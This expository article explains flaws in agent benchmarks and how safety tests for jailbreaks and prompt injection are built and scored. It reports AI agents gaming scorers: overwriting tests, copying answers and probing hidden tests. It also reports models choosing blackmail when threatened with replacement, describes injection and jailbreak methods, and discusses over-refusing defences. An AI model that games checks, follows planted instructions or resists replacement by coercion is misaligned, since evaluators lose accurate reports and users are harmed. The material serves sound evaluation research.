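Their tests were limited to one harness per benchmark. They also set the models' sampling temperature, which controls deliberate randomness in the output, to zero where possible. They note that this may make agents look steadier than at the settings that give the best accuracy.

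They also used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. On the cleaned set, success rates and most agents' predictability scores rose. When a faulty answer key marks a correct solution wrong, an agent that said it was confident looks overconfident.

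## Errors in benchmarks that distort capability scores

Faulty tasks like those in τ-bench's airline set are common enough that researchers now audit benchmarks as well as agents. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) check benchmarks for task validity and outcome validity. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the scorer reports success if and only if the agent did the task.

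In the airline example, a cancellation tool that always returned an error would break task validity, because even a perfect agent couldn't cancel JK9O19. A readable file containing the answers would also break task validity, because an agent could pass without understanding the fare rules. A scorer that accepted the cancellation of any booking, not just JK9O19, would break outcome validity.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

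Zhu and colleagues turned the two conditions into a checklist and added items on how a benchmark's developers report its results. Of the ten popular benchmarks they checked, seven had flaws in outcome validity, seven in task validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting. Only Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises, had no flaw in either kind of validity.

These counts give equal weight to small and large faults. MLE-bench, which tests machine-learning engineering, is among the seven with task flaws only because its prompt doesn't give the versions of tools such as Python. Zhu and colleagues also measured how far a fault can move a score on several of the benchmarks, which is more useful than the counts.

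### An agent that does nothing

In 38% of τ-bench's original airline tasks, the customer wants something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the correct end state is an unchanged database. An agent that returns an empty reply also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes. Zhu and colleagues also tried an agent that prints all the data it can get, which passes a few more tasks because the scorer only checks whether the reply contains the required text.

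| Agent | Airline | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 38% | 6% |
| Prints all the data | 40% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 35.2% | 61.2% |

The do-nothing agent passes the same tasks every time, so its pass^8 in the airline is also 38%.

An agent that looks up the ticket, sees that it is non-refundable and explains this to the customer has earned its pass, so not every agent's score includes 38 undeserved points. GPT-4o's total is below 38%, so it must have failed some tasks that it could have passed by staying silent. It presumably failed them by making changes that the rules forbid.

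Zhu and colleagues introduce the fault as a failure of task validity, since the agent doesn't need to know the ticketing rules, but their detailed assessment lists it under outcome validity. Both descriptions fit, because an agent that never replies to a customer hasn't served them, regardless of what the database contains.

It is unclear whether later versions of τ-bench fixed this. Sierra corrected many of the airline tasks in 2026, but the loophole remains in any task where the right answer is an unchanged database and the scorer requires nothing else. The phone tasks in τ²-bench should be safe from it, because their success conditions don't hold until somebody has fixed the phone.

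Fixing benchmark errors also makes scores harder to compare over time. Some unchanged models, for example, scored much higher on Sierra's corrected airline tasks. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) argue in *Beyond the Leaderboard* that anyone using benchmarks to measure agents' progress must separate real gains in capability from score increases caused by such corrections.

### Scores that are too high or too low

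KernelBench tests whether agents can write fast programs for graphics processors. Its scorer runs the agent's program and a correct one on random inputs and compares the results. Every test uses inputs with the same shape and memory layout, so a program that breaks on a different shape can pass. Random numbers are also useless for testing some functions. For example, softmax turns a list of n numbers into n shares that add up to 1, so the average share is always 1/n. If a task asked for that average, a program that ignored the input values and returned 1/n would pass. Zhu and colleagues had a model write extra test cases, checked them by hand, and found that KernelBench had overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points.

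OSWorld, a test of agents that operate a desktop computer, can score agents too low. Some of its checks rely on particular elements of live websites, and 13 of the 46 tasks for the Chrome browser broke when those sites changed. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered one agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points. The broken tasks make up 28% of the Chrome tasks, so the loss is that large only if the agent would have solved all 13.

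Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in web applications. In one kind of attack, the agent slips a SLEEP command into a database query and learns about the data from how long the reply takes. The scorer looked only for the word SLEEP in the database log, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query, even if the command never ran. This inflated scores by 32.5 points. Another attack required the application to contact a forbidden server, but the agent could reach that server directly. Blocking this route lowered success rates by 10 points. Zhu and colleagues report that the repairs reduced overestimation by 33 points overall.

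### How agents exploit scorers

An agent that can run code may also be able to change how its work is scored. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected ZIP file that the agent could reach. The password was needed to read the files, but not to list or replace them. An agent that replaced the tests with one that always passes (`assert 1 == 1`) could score 100% without doing any of the jobs. Zhu and colleagues showed that this was possible, not that agents had done it.

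Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, looked for shortcuts in 2,385 recorded runs from 15 benchmarks. They gave a model judge evidence from each run and asked it three things: whether the benchmark had left a shortcut within reach, whether the agent used it, and whether the scorer gave credit for the result. If an agent opened a hidden file but its submission didn't depend on the contents, the run didn't count. Where a fair comparison existed, they also calculated

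G = S_exploit − S_intended

where S_exploit is the score with the shortcut and S_intended the score on the same task without it.

The highest rate was on Frontier Science, where the judge flagged 331 of the 494 passing runs (67%). In most of the flagged runs, the agent had found the scientific paper behind the question and copied its solution. Agents passed 51% of the 960 total runs. If all the flagged runs had failed, the pass rate would have fallen to 17%, but some of those agents might have worked out the answer without the paper.

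AutoLab was close behind, with 24 of 36 runs flagged. The judge flagged no more than 22% of the runs on any other benchmark. For five benchmarks, the researchers had preselected suspicious runs, so those rates don't show how common shortcuts are on the whole benchmark. Four of the five sets of runs with no flags came from internal test suites, whose solutions may be harder to find online.

The judge was fairly accurate on a sample of human-labelled Frontier Science runs. It flagged 29 of the 38 runs that copied a source and 2 of the 12 that did not. The true rate of copying may therefore be somewhat higher than the reported rate.

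In the five cases with a comparison, G ranged from 0.45 to 1 on a scale where 1 is full marks. These are individual cases, not averages for the benchmarks. The 1 came from an empty submission that received full credit on WildClawBench, an exploit that required no strategy at all. Others are harder to spot, such as these two that Shao and colleagues built to test their method:

- A task asked for the causes and effects in a set of data, but the software that generated the data always listed causes before their effects. A program that used this order scored 0.639, compared with 0.018 without it.
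- A speed test used the same inputs for its warm-up and its timed run. A program could save the answers during the warm-up and look them up when the clock started.

Saving answers for reuse is ordinary engineering, and an employer would probably be pleased if an agent found a published solution instead of working one out itself. These actions distort a score only when readers take the score as evidence of an ability the agent didn't need for the task.

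A shortcut also doesn't always change the result. Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog, describes a study by the coding-tool company Cursor of Claude Opus 4.8 on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro. In 63% of its successful runs, the model had retrieved the fix from the project's history or the web. When Cursor closed off the history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Retrieved fixes had accounted for about 55 points of the original score, but the score fell by only 14 points. If this second-hand account is right, the model could have solved most of those tasks without retrieving the fix, and counting shortcuts greatly overstates how much they inflate a score.

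### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

The same uncertainty can make a result almost unusable. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested in its standard harness. On one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to get information about the secret tests, and on another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

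The estimate depends on what happens to the cheating runs:

| Cheating runs count as | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing; METR discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

How cheating is scored can change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of the same length. It solves three and fails three without cheating, and cheats on the other four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if those runs are excluded and 70% if they count as successes. The horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50%, so these rules would put it below, at and above the length of these tasks, respectively. The horizon is also harder to estimate because there are few long tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's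 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more.

None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure gives the model no credit for tasks it could have solved honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding those runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the 11.3-hour figure would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, but METR doesn't consider any of the estimates robust. It concluded from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared that the model probably wasn't far ahead of its rivals.

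METR also believes that the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. Its report had to pass a review by OpenAI before publication, although METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench

SWE-bench tasks ask an agent to fix a problem in a real software project. The scorer runs two sets of hidden tests from the project. One set checks that the agent fixed the problem, and the other checks that the fix didn't break anything else. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks that engineers screened for faults.

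OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 tasks that the model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one set of tests imported a function called get_annotation, which the task never mentioned, so a correct fix without that function failed. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the task hadn't mentioned.

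Those 82 tasks make up 16% of the benchmark. If no agent could pass them honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best agents had already reached 80.9%. However, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option that the task didn't mention, and the model's reasoning shows it remembered the option from the project's release notes. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce fixes or task descriptions from memory. Overly strict tests lowered scores and memorised solutions raised them, so the total error is hard to estimate.

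Because OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, its audit reveals little about tests that are too easy to pass. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work that found agents passing about 5% of the Verified tasks without fixing the problem. In their example, a program fits a curve to pairs of x and y values, some of which are missing. An agent's patch removed missing x values and missing y values separately, which can mismatch the remaining values. The project's test didn't catch this because its x and y values were missing from the same rows.

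OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in the eight months before the new audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. AI agents reviewed the tasks and a researcher made the final judgment, which gave a count of 200 (27.4%). Human engineers counted 249 (34.1%). The engineers looked only at tasks that an automated filter had flagged, so both counts could miss other broken tasks.

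If all the broken tasks were impossible, no agent could score above 66% to 73%, depending on which count is right. The best score is 80.3%, so agents pass some of them, partly because some tests are too lenient. The engineers gave this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. Other passes could come from memory, a good guess at an unstated requirement, or a copied fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

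### Reading the logs

A benchmark score measures a model together with its harness, and the harness can contain errors of its own. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs. On one web benchmark, Claude models did better in a harness called BrowserUse and OpenAI's models did better in one called SeeAct, so a comparison using only one harness would have favoured one company's models. With the same model, harnesses built for a particular benchmark also usually beat a general-purpose one, in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench and 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified.

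Kapoor and colleagues then used language models to search the logs for particular kinds of behaviour and checked a sample of the results by hand. They found a serious fault in a harness from τ-bench's official repository. The harness showed the agent worked examples before each task, and some of these came from the benchmark itself. The researchers had already paid for the runs when they discovered this, and had to exclude them.

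They also found eight cases on AssistantBench, a test of web research, in which the agent had located the benchmark's answers online. On two science benchmarks, some agents tried to pass the tests by writing plausible results directly into their code instead of calculating them.

Other problems probably lowered scores. In roughly 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks, the agent had run into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file. These obstacles didn't necessarily cause the failures, since agents often recover from errors. Agents on AssistantBench also received conflicting instructions for when they couldn't find the information. The benchmark's instructions were to return a blank answer, while the harness's were to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some agents explained why they had no answer, and the scorer counted the explanation as a wrong answer.

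Reading an agent's logs can reveal differences between failures that receive the same score. An agent that gives up on a web task and one that leaks the user's credit card details while trying to finish it can both score zero. Kapoor and colleagues found agents booking flights with the wrong card, which would matter far more to a customer than an unanswered request.

### Checks that catch these faults

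The easiest check is to run an agent that does nothing. This would have exposed the loophole in τ-bench and the empty submission that earned full marks on WildClawBench. Yet nine of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed didn't report a score for any trivial agent. Tasks on which a do-nothing agent scores well may still be worth keeping, because recognising an impossible request is a useful ability. The scorer could require the agent to look up the booking and tell the customer why it is refusing.

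A scripted solver carries out a known correct solution. If the scorer fails it, the task, the tools or the scorer is faulty. Running one regularly would probably have caught OSWorld's broken website checks. But it can't detect tests that accept only the known solution. SWE-bench Verified met all of the checklist's items on task validity. It met the one for a solver because the original developers' fix passes the tests. OpenAI still found at least 82 faulty tasks in the benchmark. Catching those requires a second correct solution, written by someone who has seen only the task description.

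Reading logs is the best way to find leaked examples, copied answers and crashes that nobody anticipated. It is most useful when testers read successful runs as well as failed ones, because a run that takes a shortcut is scored as a pass. A model can do much of the reading, but people need to check a sample. The model judge used by Shao and colleagues missed about a quarter of the copied solutions in their labelled set.

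Isolation can prevent some shortcuts. The tests and answers should be on a machine that the agent can't read or change, and the environment should be reset between runs. For coding tasks, this also means removing later versions of the project from its history and blocking websites that contain the fix. Isolation is harder when the task requires web research, and it can't remove what a model memorised in training. OpenAI's answer to memorisation is to have experts write new tasks and keep them private.

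Shao and colleagues recommend repeating these checks whenever the tasks, agents, harness or scorer change. A stronger agent may find a shortcut that earlier ones missed, even if the benchmark hasn't changed.

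## How adversarial safety tests are built and scored

A capability benchmark with a weak scorer can make an agent look more able than it is. Safety benchmarks have a further problem, because an agent can look safe when it tried to cause harm and failed. How much this matters depends on where the harm comes from and which measures the benchmark reports. Besides the attack success rate, the common ones are:

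- The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the agent declines.
- The harm score is how much of a harmful task the agent completed, averaged over tasks.
- Task success is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes. Tests with planted instructions usually report it both with and without the attack.

### Harmful requests from the user

For AgentHarm, Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote ten tasks for each of 11 kinds of harm, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment. Each of the 110 tasks has four versions, because the request can be detailed or vaguer and can come with or without a hint about which tool to call first. The tasks need between two and eight tools, all of them imitations. The email tool, for example, reports that it has sent the message but sends nothing. Using imitations makes the test safe and repeatable, but it also makes the crimes easier than real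 ones, so a high score doesn't prove that an agent could really buy a forged passport.

Code does most of the scoring. In the passport task, a model judge decides only whether the email asks for a passport with the right details. An agent that passes some checks gets partial credit. The judge that records refusals reads all the agent's messages, because some agents make several tool calls before they decline.

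The results from 2024 are now history, but they show how the measures relate to each other:

| Model | Refusal rate | Harm score | Harm score when it didn't refuse | Score on harmless counterparts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 1.1% | 82.2% | 83.0% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 48.9% | 48.4% | 90.1% | 89.9% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 76.1% | 20.7% | 79.7% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 75.5% | 7.4% | 29.3% | 39.7% |

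The models received these requests without any trick to get round their training. Mistral Large 2 refused almost nothing.

Models tend to refuse harmful requests less often as agents than as chatbots. When Andriushchenko and colleagues rewrote some of the tasks so that a written answer was enough, GPT-4o's refusal rate rose from 50% to 73%. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in *Tool Specifications Matter*. Llama 3.1 8B refused 58% of harmful requests as a chatbot but only 3% of the same requests as an agent. They examined the model's internal activity for a signal that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the separation was 0.93 for the chatbot and 0.74 for the agent. Rewriting the tool descriptions as plain text, without the machine-readable schema, raised the agent's score to 0.89. Keeping the schema but replacing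 its words with nonsense hardly helped. Pan and colleagues suggest that models learn in training to associate schemas with taking action.

Llama 3.1 8B had a very different result on AgentHarm, where it refused 94% of requests. The two tests used different requests and different prompts, and either could account for the gap. A refusal rate, like any other score, therefore describes a model on a particular set of requests in a particular harness.

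A user can also hide a harmful goal by splitting it into steps that look innocent. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHazard*, built 2,653 cases on this principle. The agent typically gets a folder with a broken or unfinished file and has to diagnose the problem and complete the file, but the only valid completion carries out the harmful goal. A model judge reads the whole run and decides whether the agent caused harm. The results varied greatly between harnesses:

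| Model | Attack success in Claude Code | Attack success in OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 24.6% | 71.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 78.3% | 50.0% |
| GLM-4.6 | 82.9% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 57.8% | 64.1% |

Feng and colleagues write that attacks succeeded more often in OpenClaw than in Claude Code, but the opposite is true for Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.6. These gaps are hard to interpret. Kimi K2, for example, may have been more cautious in Claude Code or just worse at operating it.

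### Attempts and completions

It helps to split the harm score into two parts:

harm score = share of harmful tasks attempted × average completion of those attempts

If an agent attempts 40% of harmful tasks and completes half of those, its harm score is 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. A more capable agent that attempts the same 40% and completes 90% of them scores 36%. The second agent does more harm, even though it attempts harmful tasks no more often.

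An agent that attempts only 22% of harmful tasks but completes 90% of them also scores about 20%. By that score, it looks as safe as the first agent, although it refuses 78% of harmful requests and the first refuses only 60%.

Something like this happened with two models on AgentHarm. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Sonnet refused about equally often, but Claude's harm score was almost three times as high. The harmless counterparts explain most of the difference. Gemini scored 40% on them and Claude 74%, so Gemini was much worse at tasks of this kind whether or not they were criminal. Some of its low harm score was incompetence. (The comparison is a little uneven, because a software error forced Andriushchenko and colleagues to leave out about 16% of the tasks for Gemini models.)

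The harm score therefore counts a failed attempt as wholly or partly safe. An agent that tries to find a forger, writes a faulty tool call and gives up scores close to zero, like an agent that refused at once. This may be acceptable to a company that has already chosen its agent, because completed harm is what reaches other people. But the score is a poor guide to what will happen when the company upgrades the model or improves the harness, because the failed attempts may then start to succeed.

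The refusal rate helps here, but subtracting it from 100% doesn't give the attempt rate, because an agent that misunderstands the request or crashes has neither refused nor really attempted the crime. To count attempts directly, testers must define the first harmful step, such as the first message to the forger.

Testers can also use the harmless counterparts to check whether a jailbreak, which is wording intended to make a model drop its refusals, makes the model less coherent. Some jailbreaks have this effect, which limits the damage the model can do. Andriushchenko and colleagues' jailbreak left coherence intact. With it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9% on the harmful tasks it didn't refuse, compared with 82.0% on the harmless ones.

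### Instructions planted in data

Prompt injection tests have an innocent user. In *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024), the user might ask for reviews of a dentist, and one of the reviews is actually an instruction to book an appointment. The benchmark combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases. Thirty of the attacker instructions cause direct harm, such as transferring money or unlocking the front door, and the other 32 steal data.

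InjecAgent starts in the middle of a run. It assumes that the agent has called the right tool and gives it a result containing the attacker's instructions. The attack succeeds if the agent then calls the tool the attacker wants. In data theft, the agent must also send the data to the attacker, so GPT-4 makes up data for it to send. The test takes few resources to run, but it doesn't show whether the agent would have finished the user's task.

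Zhan and colleagues took some care to distinguish resistance from incompetence. GPT-4 drafted the attacker's instructions, and about 30% of the drafts lacked a detail that the tool needed, such as the currency for a sale. An agent following such an instruction would have had to ask for the missing detail, and the test would have counted this as resistance. The researchers added these details by hand. They also excluded runs with invalid output from their main attack success rate, which was 24% for GPT-4.

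AgentDojo runs the whole task. Debenedetti and colleagues simulated an office, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank, and paired every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting:

| Setting | User tasks | Attacker goals | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel agency | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Bank | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

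Each user task has a reference sequence of calls, used here mainly to show what the agent will read, so that the instruction can be planted there. Checking both goals with code is especially useful in these tests because an instruction that fools the agent could also fool a model judge that reads the same text.

Debenedetti and colleagues count a user task as successful under attack only if the agent completes it without causing any of the attacker's side effects. Most of the models they tested lost 10 to 25 percentage points of task success when attacked. An attacker can therefore do damage by distracting the agent from its work, even without achieving a specific goal.

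The success rate for a single goal can also hide partial harm. In the travel setting, one attacker wanted the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and to email him the user's personal information. GPT-4o never did both, so the attack success rate was 0%, but it often did one of them. Leaking the information would harm the user even if the agent didn't book the hotel.

Testers can measure how much of an agent's safety comes from inability by giving it the attacker's goal as an ordinary user request. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes this as a baseline for what is achievable. Suppose an agent can do half of the attacker's tasks when a user asks for them openly, and the attack success rate is 25%. The attack then succeeds on about half of the tasks the agent can do, which is much more worrying than 25% sounds.

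### Results from 2026

*ClawSafety* is a more recent and harsher test. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawSafety*, gave personal assistants access to realistic folders, emails and web pages in five lines of work, including law and finance. Each of the 120 cases is a conversation of up to 64 turns, and the agent does more than 40 turns of ordinary work before it meets the planted content. That content arrives in a skill file (a document that tells the agent how to do a job), an email from a trusted sender, or a web page. An attack succeeds only if the agent fully completes the harmful action. These are the success rates in the OpenClaw harness:

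| Model | Overall | Web page | Email | Skill file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 20.0% | 45.0% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.0% | 37.5% | 55.0% | 72.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.8% | 45.0% | 60.0% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 67.5% | 52.5% | 67.5% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 75.0% | 60.0% | 75.0% | 90.0% |

All five models did worst with skill files, which agents have most reason to trust. The rates are high partly because Wei and colleagues kept refining the planted content against leading models. These rates show what a patient attacker can achieve, but they probably don't show how often an assistant would fail against the crude attempts in an ordinary inbox.

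The overall rate also hides large differences between kinds of harm. Sonnet 4.6 never forwarded a password or destroyed data, but 65% of the attempts to make it leak other data succeeded. The overall rate of 40% therefore overstates the risk for a company mainly worried about deletion and understates it for one mainly worried about leaks of such data.

Wei and colleagues also tested Sonnet 4.6 in two other harnesses, where the overall rates were 45.8% and 48.6%. The larger gap is about ten cases out of 120, so chance could account for much of it.

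Smaller models still do poorly on older tests. *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-8B had a harm score of 50% on AgentHarm. On AgentDojo, attackers achieved their goal in 22% of cases, and the agent completed the user's task in 54%.

### A planted instruction in the airline's records

The airline example needs only one change to become a prompt injection test. Suppose the remarks field of reservation JK9O19 now contains an instruction to cancel a stranger's booking, QX7R2M. The customer, her request, the policy and the tools are the same as before. The agent calls get_reservation_details and reads the instruction along with the fare and the date of purchase. What it does next might be scored like this:

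| What the agent does | Customer's request | Attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Cancels JK9O19 only | Done | Not met |
| Cancels both bookings | Done, with a harmful side effect | Met |
| Cancels QX7R2M only | Not done | Met |
| Becomes suspicious and stops | Not done | Not met |
| Tries to cancel QX7R2M but mistypes the number, then cancels JK9O19 | Done | Not met |

The last run gets the same scores as the first, even though the agent obeyed the attacker. The attempt would appear only in the record of the agent's tool calls.

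The original run, in which the agent made two lookups and cancelled JK9O19, doesn't test how the agent handles planted instructions, because its records contained none. An agent that ignores such instructions and an agent that follows every instruction it reads would both be expected to make the same three calls. An agent could therefore pass the original task in all eight runs and still cancel the stranger's booking in all eight runs of the variant.

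The extra call to get_user_details was harmless in the original task, but here it could expose the agent to the attack. If the attacker had planted the instruction in the customer's profile, only the agent that looked up the profile would have seen it, because the reference trajectory doesn't include that lookup.

One defence that Debenedetti and colleagues tested would probably not help the airline. The agent chooses the tools it needs for the user's task before it reads any outside content, and then works with only those. This cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o to 7.5%, mainly because many user tasks only involve reading, while the attacker needs to change something. In 17% of the cases, however, the user's task needs the same tools as the attack. The airline has the same problem, because the agent can't cancel JK9O19 without cancel_reservation.

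*ASTRA* (Hazan, Mathov and colleagues, 2025) includes a travel agent among its ten simulated assistants. It classifies following an instruction in a tool's result separately from breaking a rule set by the operator. An agent that cancelled QX7R2M would do both, since nobody had agreed to the cancellation. The distinction is useful to developers because a consent check in the cancellation tool would stop the agent from breaking the rule, whether or not a planted instruction prompted the cancellation, but wouldn't stop it from following other planted instructions.

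### Harm without an attacker

An agent can also cause harm without anyone intending it. ToolEmu tests this with requests that leave out important information. For example, a customer might ask an airline's assistant to "clear out my old bookings" without saying whether that includes a flight next week that she booked a year ago. A careful agent would ask her about that flight instead of cancelling it.

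*Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (Ruan et al., 2024) uses a language model to simulate tools instead of building them. The model generates plausible results for each call, and another model grades the run. Researchers can therefore test how an agent uses traffic controls or a bank account without connecting it to real ones. The benchmark has 144 cases and 36 sets of tools. Debenedetti and colleagues consider emulation unsuitable for testing prompt injection, because a planted instruction might also hijack the model that simulates the tools. This is less of a concern in tests without an attacker.

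The emulator and the grader can still be wrong. When people checked the failures that ToolEmu had found, they judged that 68.8% would also be failures in the real world. The *ToolEmu poster* gives these failure rates:

| Agent | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 62.0% |
| Vicuna 13B | 54.6% |
| Vicuna 7B | 45.0% |
| Claude 2 | 44.3% |
| GPT-4 | 39.4% |
| GPT-4 with a safety prompt | 23.9% |
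| An agent that takes no action | 0% |

If the 68.8% figure holds for GPT-4, about 27% of its runs contained a realistic failure, plus any that the grader missed. The agent that did nothing had a perfect safety score, and the smaller Vicuna model failed less often than the larger one, perhaps because it could do less.

Other tests without an attacker put the agent under pressure. In 2025 Anthropic described experiments on what it called agentic misalignment, meaning that a model chooses a harmful action on its own initiative. The experiments gave models considerable autonomy and put an obstacle in the way of their goals. Models from every provider tested chose harmful actions at least some of the time, including blackmail, corporate espionage and, in extreme scenarios, actions that could lead to someone's death. In the blackmail scenario, the model had a chance to stop an imminent event.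 Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real use at the time. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) includes a version of Anthropic's account.

In an airline version, the assistant might handle a manager's email. One message shows that he will replace the assistant that evening, and another contains a secret about his private life. The scorer counts the runs in which the assistant threatens to reveal the secret.

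A rate of 30% in this test would be alarming, but it would apply only to this situation, and managers rarely leave both messages in the same inbox. The rate also depends on what else the assistant could do. If the scenario leaves no harmless way to object, more runs will end in blackmail. Such tests are much better at showing that a behaviour is possible than at showing how often to expect it.

Ability also affects the score. An agent that didn't connect the two emails would never blackmail anyone, so it would score as well as one that considered blackmail and decided against it. Anthropic attributes the harmful actions to deliberate reasoning, not confusion. Checking that requires reading the model's reasoning as well as counting the threats.

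### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

A test with a fixed attack measures resistance to that attack. The result can change completely with a different one, as two of AgentHarm's attacks show. One is a jailbreak template that Andriushchenko and colleagues used on all the models. The other is a setting, offered by some providers, that forces the model to call a tool. These are the harm scores:

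| Model | Direct request | Jailbreak template | Forced tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 11.1% | 6.6% | 33.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5% | 68.7% | 26.9% |
| GPT-4o | 48.4% | 72.7% | 57.7% |

Claude 3 Haiku seems about ten times as safe as Claude 3.5 Sonnet when attacked with the template, but slightly less safe when tool calls are forced. Haiku also refused more often with the template than with no attack.

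InjecAgent produced a similar reversal when Zhan and colleagues repeated the test with a standard phrase added to give the planted instruction more force. The phrase raised the attack success rate against GPT-4 from 24% to 47% but lowered it against Claude 2 from 11% to 3%, possibly because the phrase made the attack easier for Claude 2 to detect. They acknowledge that developers could easily filter out a fixed phrase, and call their approach "point-in-time".

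Real attackers can change their approach when it fails. In an adaptive attack, testers do the same, choosing or rewriting the attack according to how the agent and its defences respond. Debenedetti and colleagues tried a simple form of this on GPT-4o, counting a case as successful if any of four wordings of the planted instruction worked. The success rate was about ten percentage points higher than with the best single wording. They argued that it is very easy to design a defence against any particular attack, so they built AgentDojo to let researchers add new ones.

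*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tests 13 models on AgentDojo through two routes of attack, with identical scoring for both, to examine whether comparisons between models stay the same.

An attacker needs to succeed only once, so the relevant measure is closer to pass@k (at least one success in k attempts) than to pass^k (success in all k attempts). If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, 16 attempts would give an 81% chance of at least one success. On AgentHarm, taking the best of five attempts with the jailbreak template raised Mistral Large 2's harm score from 67% to 91%.

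Wei and colleagues ran every case three times and recorded the majority outcome, which can hide attacks that work only some of the time. An attack with a one-in-three chance of working on each run would be recorded as a success in only 26% of cases, though it would work at least once in 70% of them.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *EvoSafeHarness*, use software to write a protective harness for a particular model and kind of work. They give their attacker 16 attempts per task and report that the attack success rate stayed below 18% on one benchmark. This is stronger evidence than the same rate with one attempt per task would be. If all tasks were equally hard to attack and the attempts were independent, the success rate per attempt would be little more than 1%. But the result covers only one automated attacker with a fixed budget, and a person with a week to study the harness might do better.

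### Agents that refuse too much

A defence can also look safe by blocking everything, so Li and colleagues report task success alongside the attack success rate. On AgentDojo, both their harness and an earlier defence called CaMeL reduced the attack success rate to 0%, but agents completed 82.8% of user tasks with their harness and about half as many with CaMeL.

On another benchmark, their harness and a defence called Progent also had similar attack success rates, but very different costs:

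| Defence | Harmful user requests that succeeded | Planted instructions that succeeded | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.9% | 40.4% | 83.1% |
| EvoSafeHarness | 12.6% | 7.4% | 79.8% |
| Progent | 14.7% | 6.3% | 56.4% |

The same issue comes up in training. For AgentSafeEvo, Wang and colleagues train an agent on a reward that adds two scores, +1 or −1 for safety and +1 or −1 for completing the legitimate part of the task. An agent that ignores a planted instruction and finishes the user's job gets 2. An agent that refuses everything gets 0, and so does one that does both the user's job and the attacker's. The reward therefore discourages blanket refusal, but no more than it discourages carrying out the attacker's instruction alongside the user's job. When the whole request is harmful, a safe refusal gets the full 2 points.

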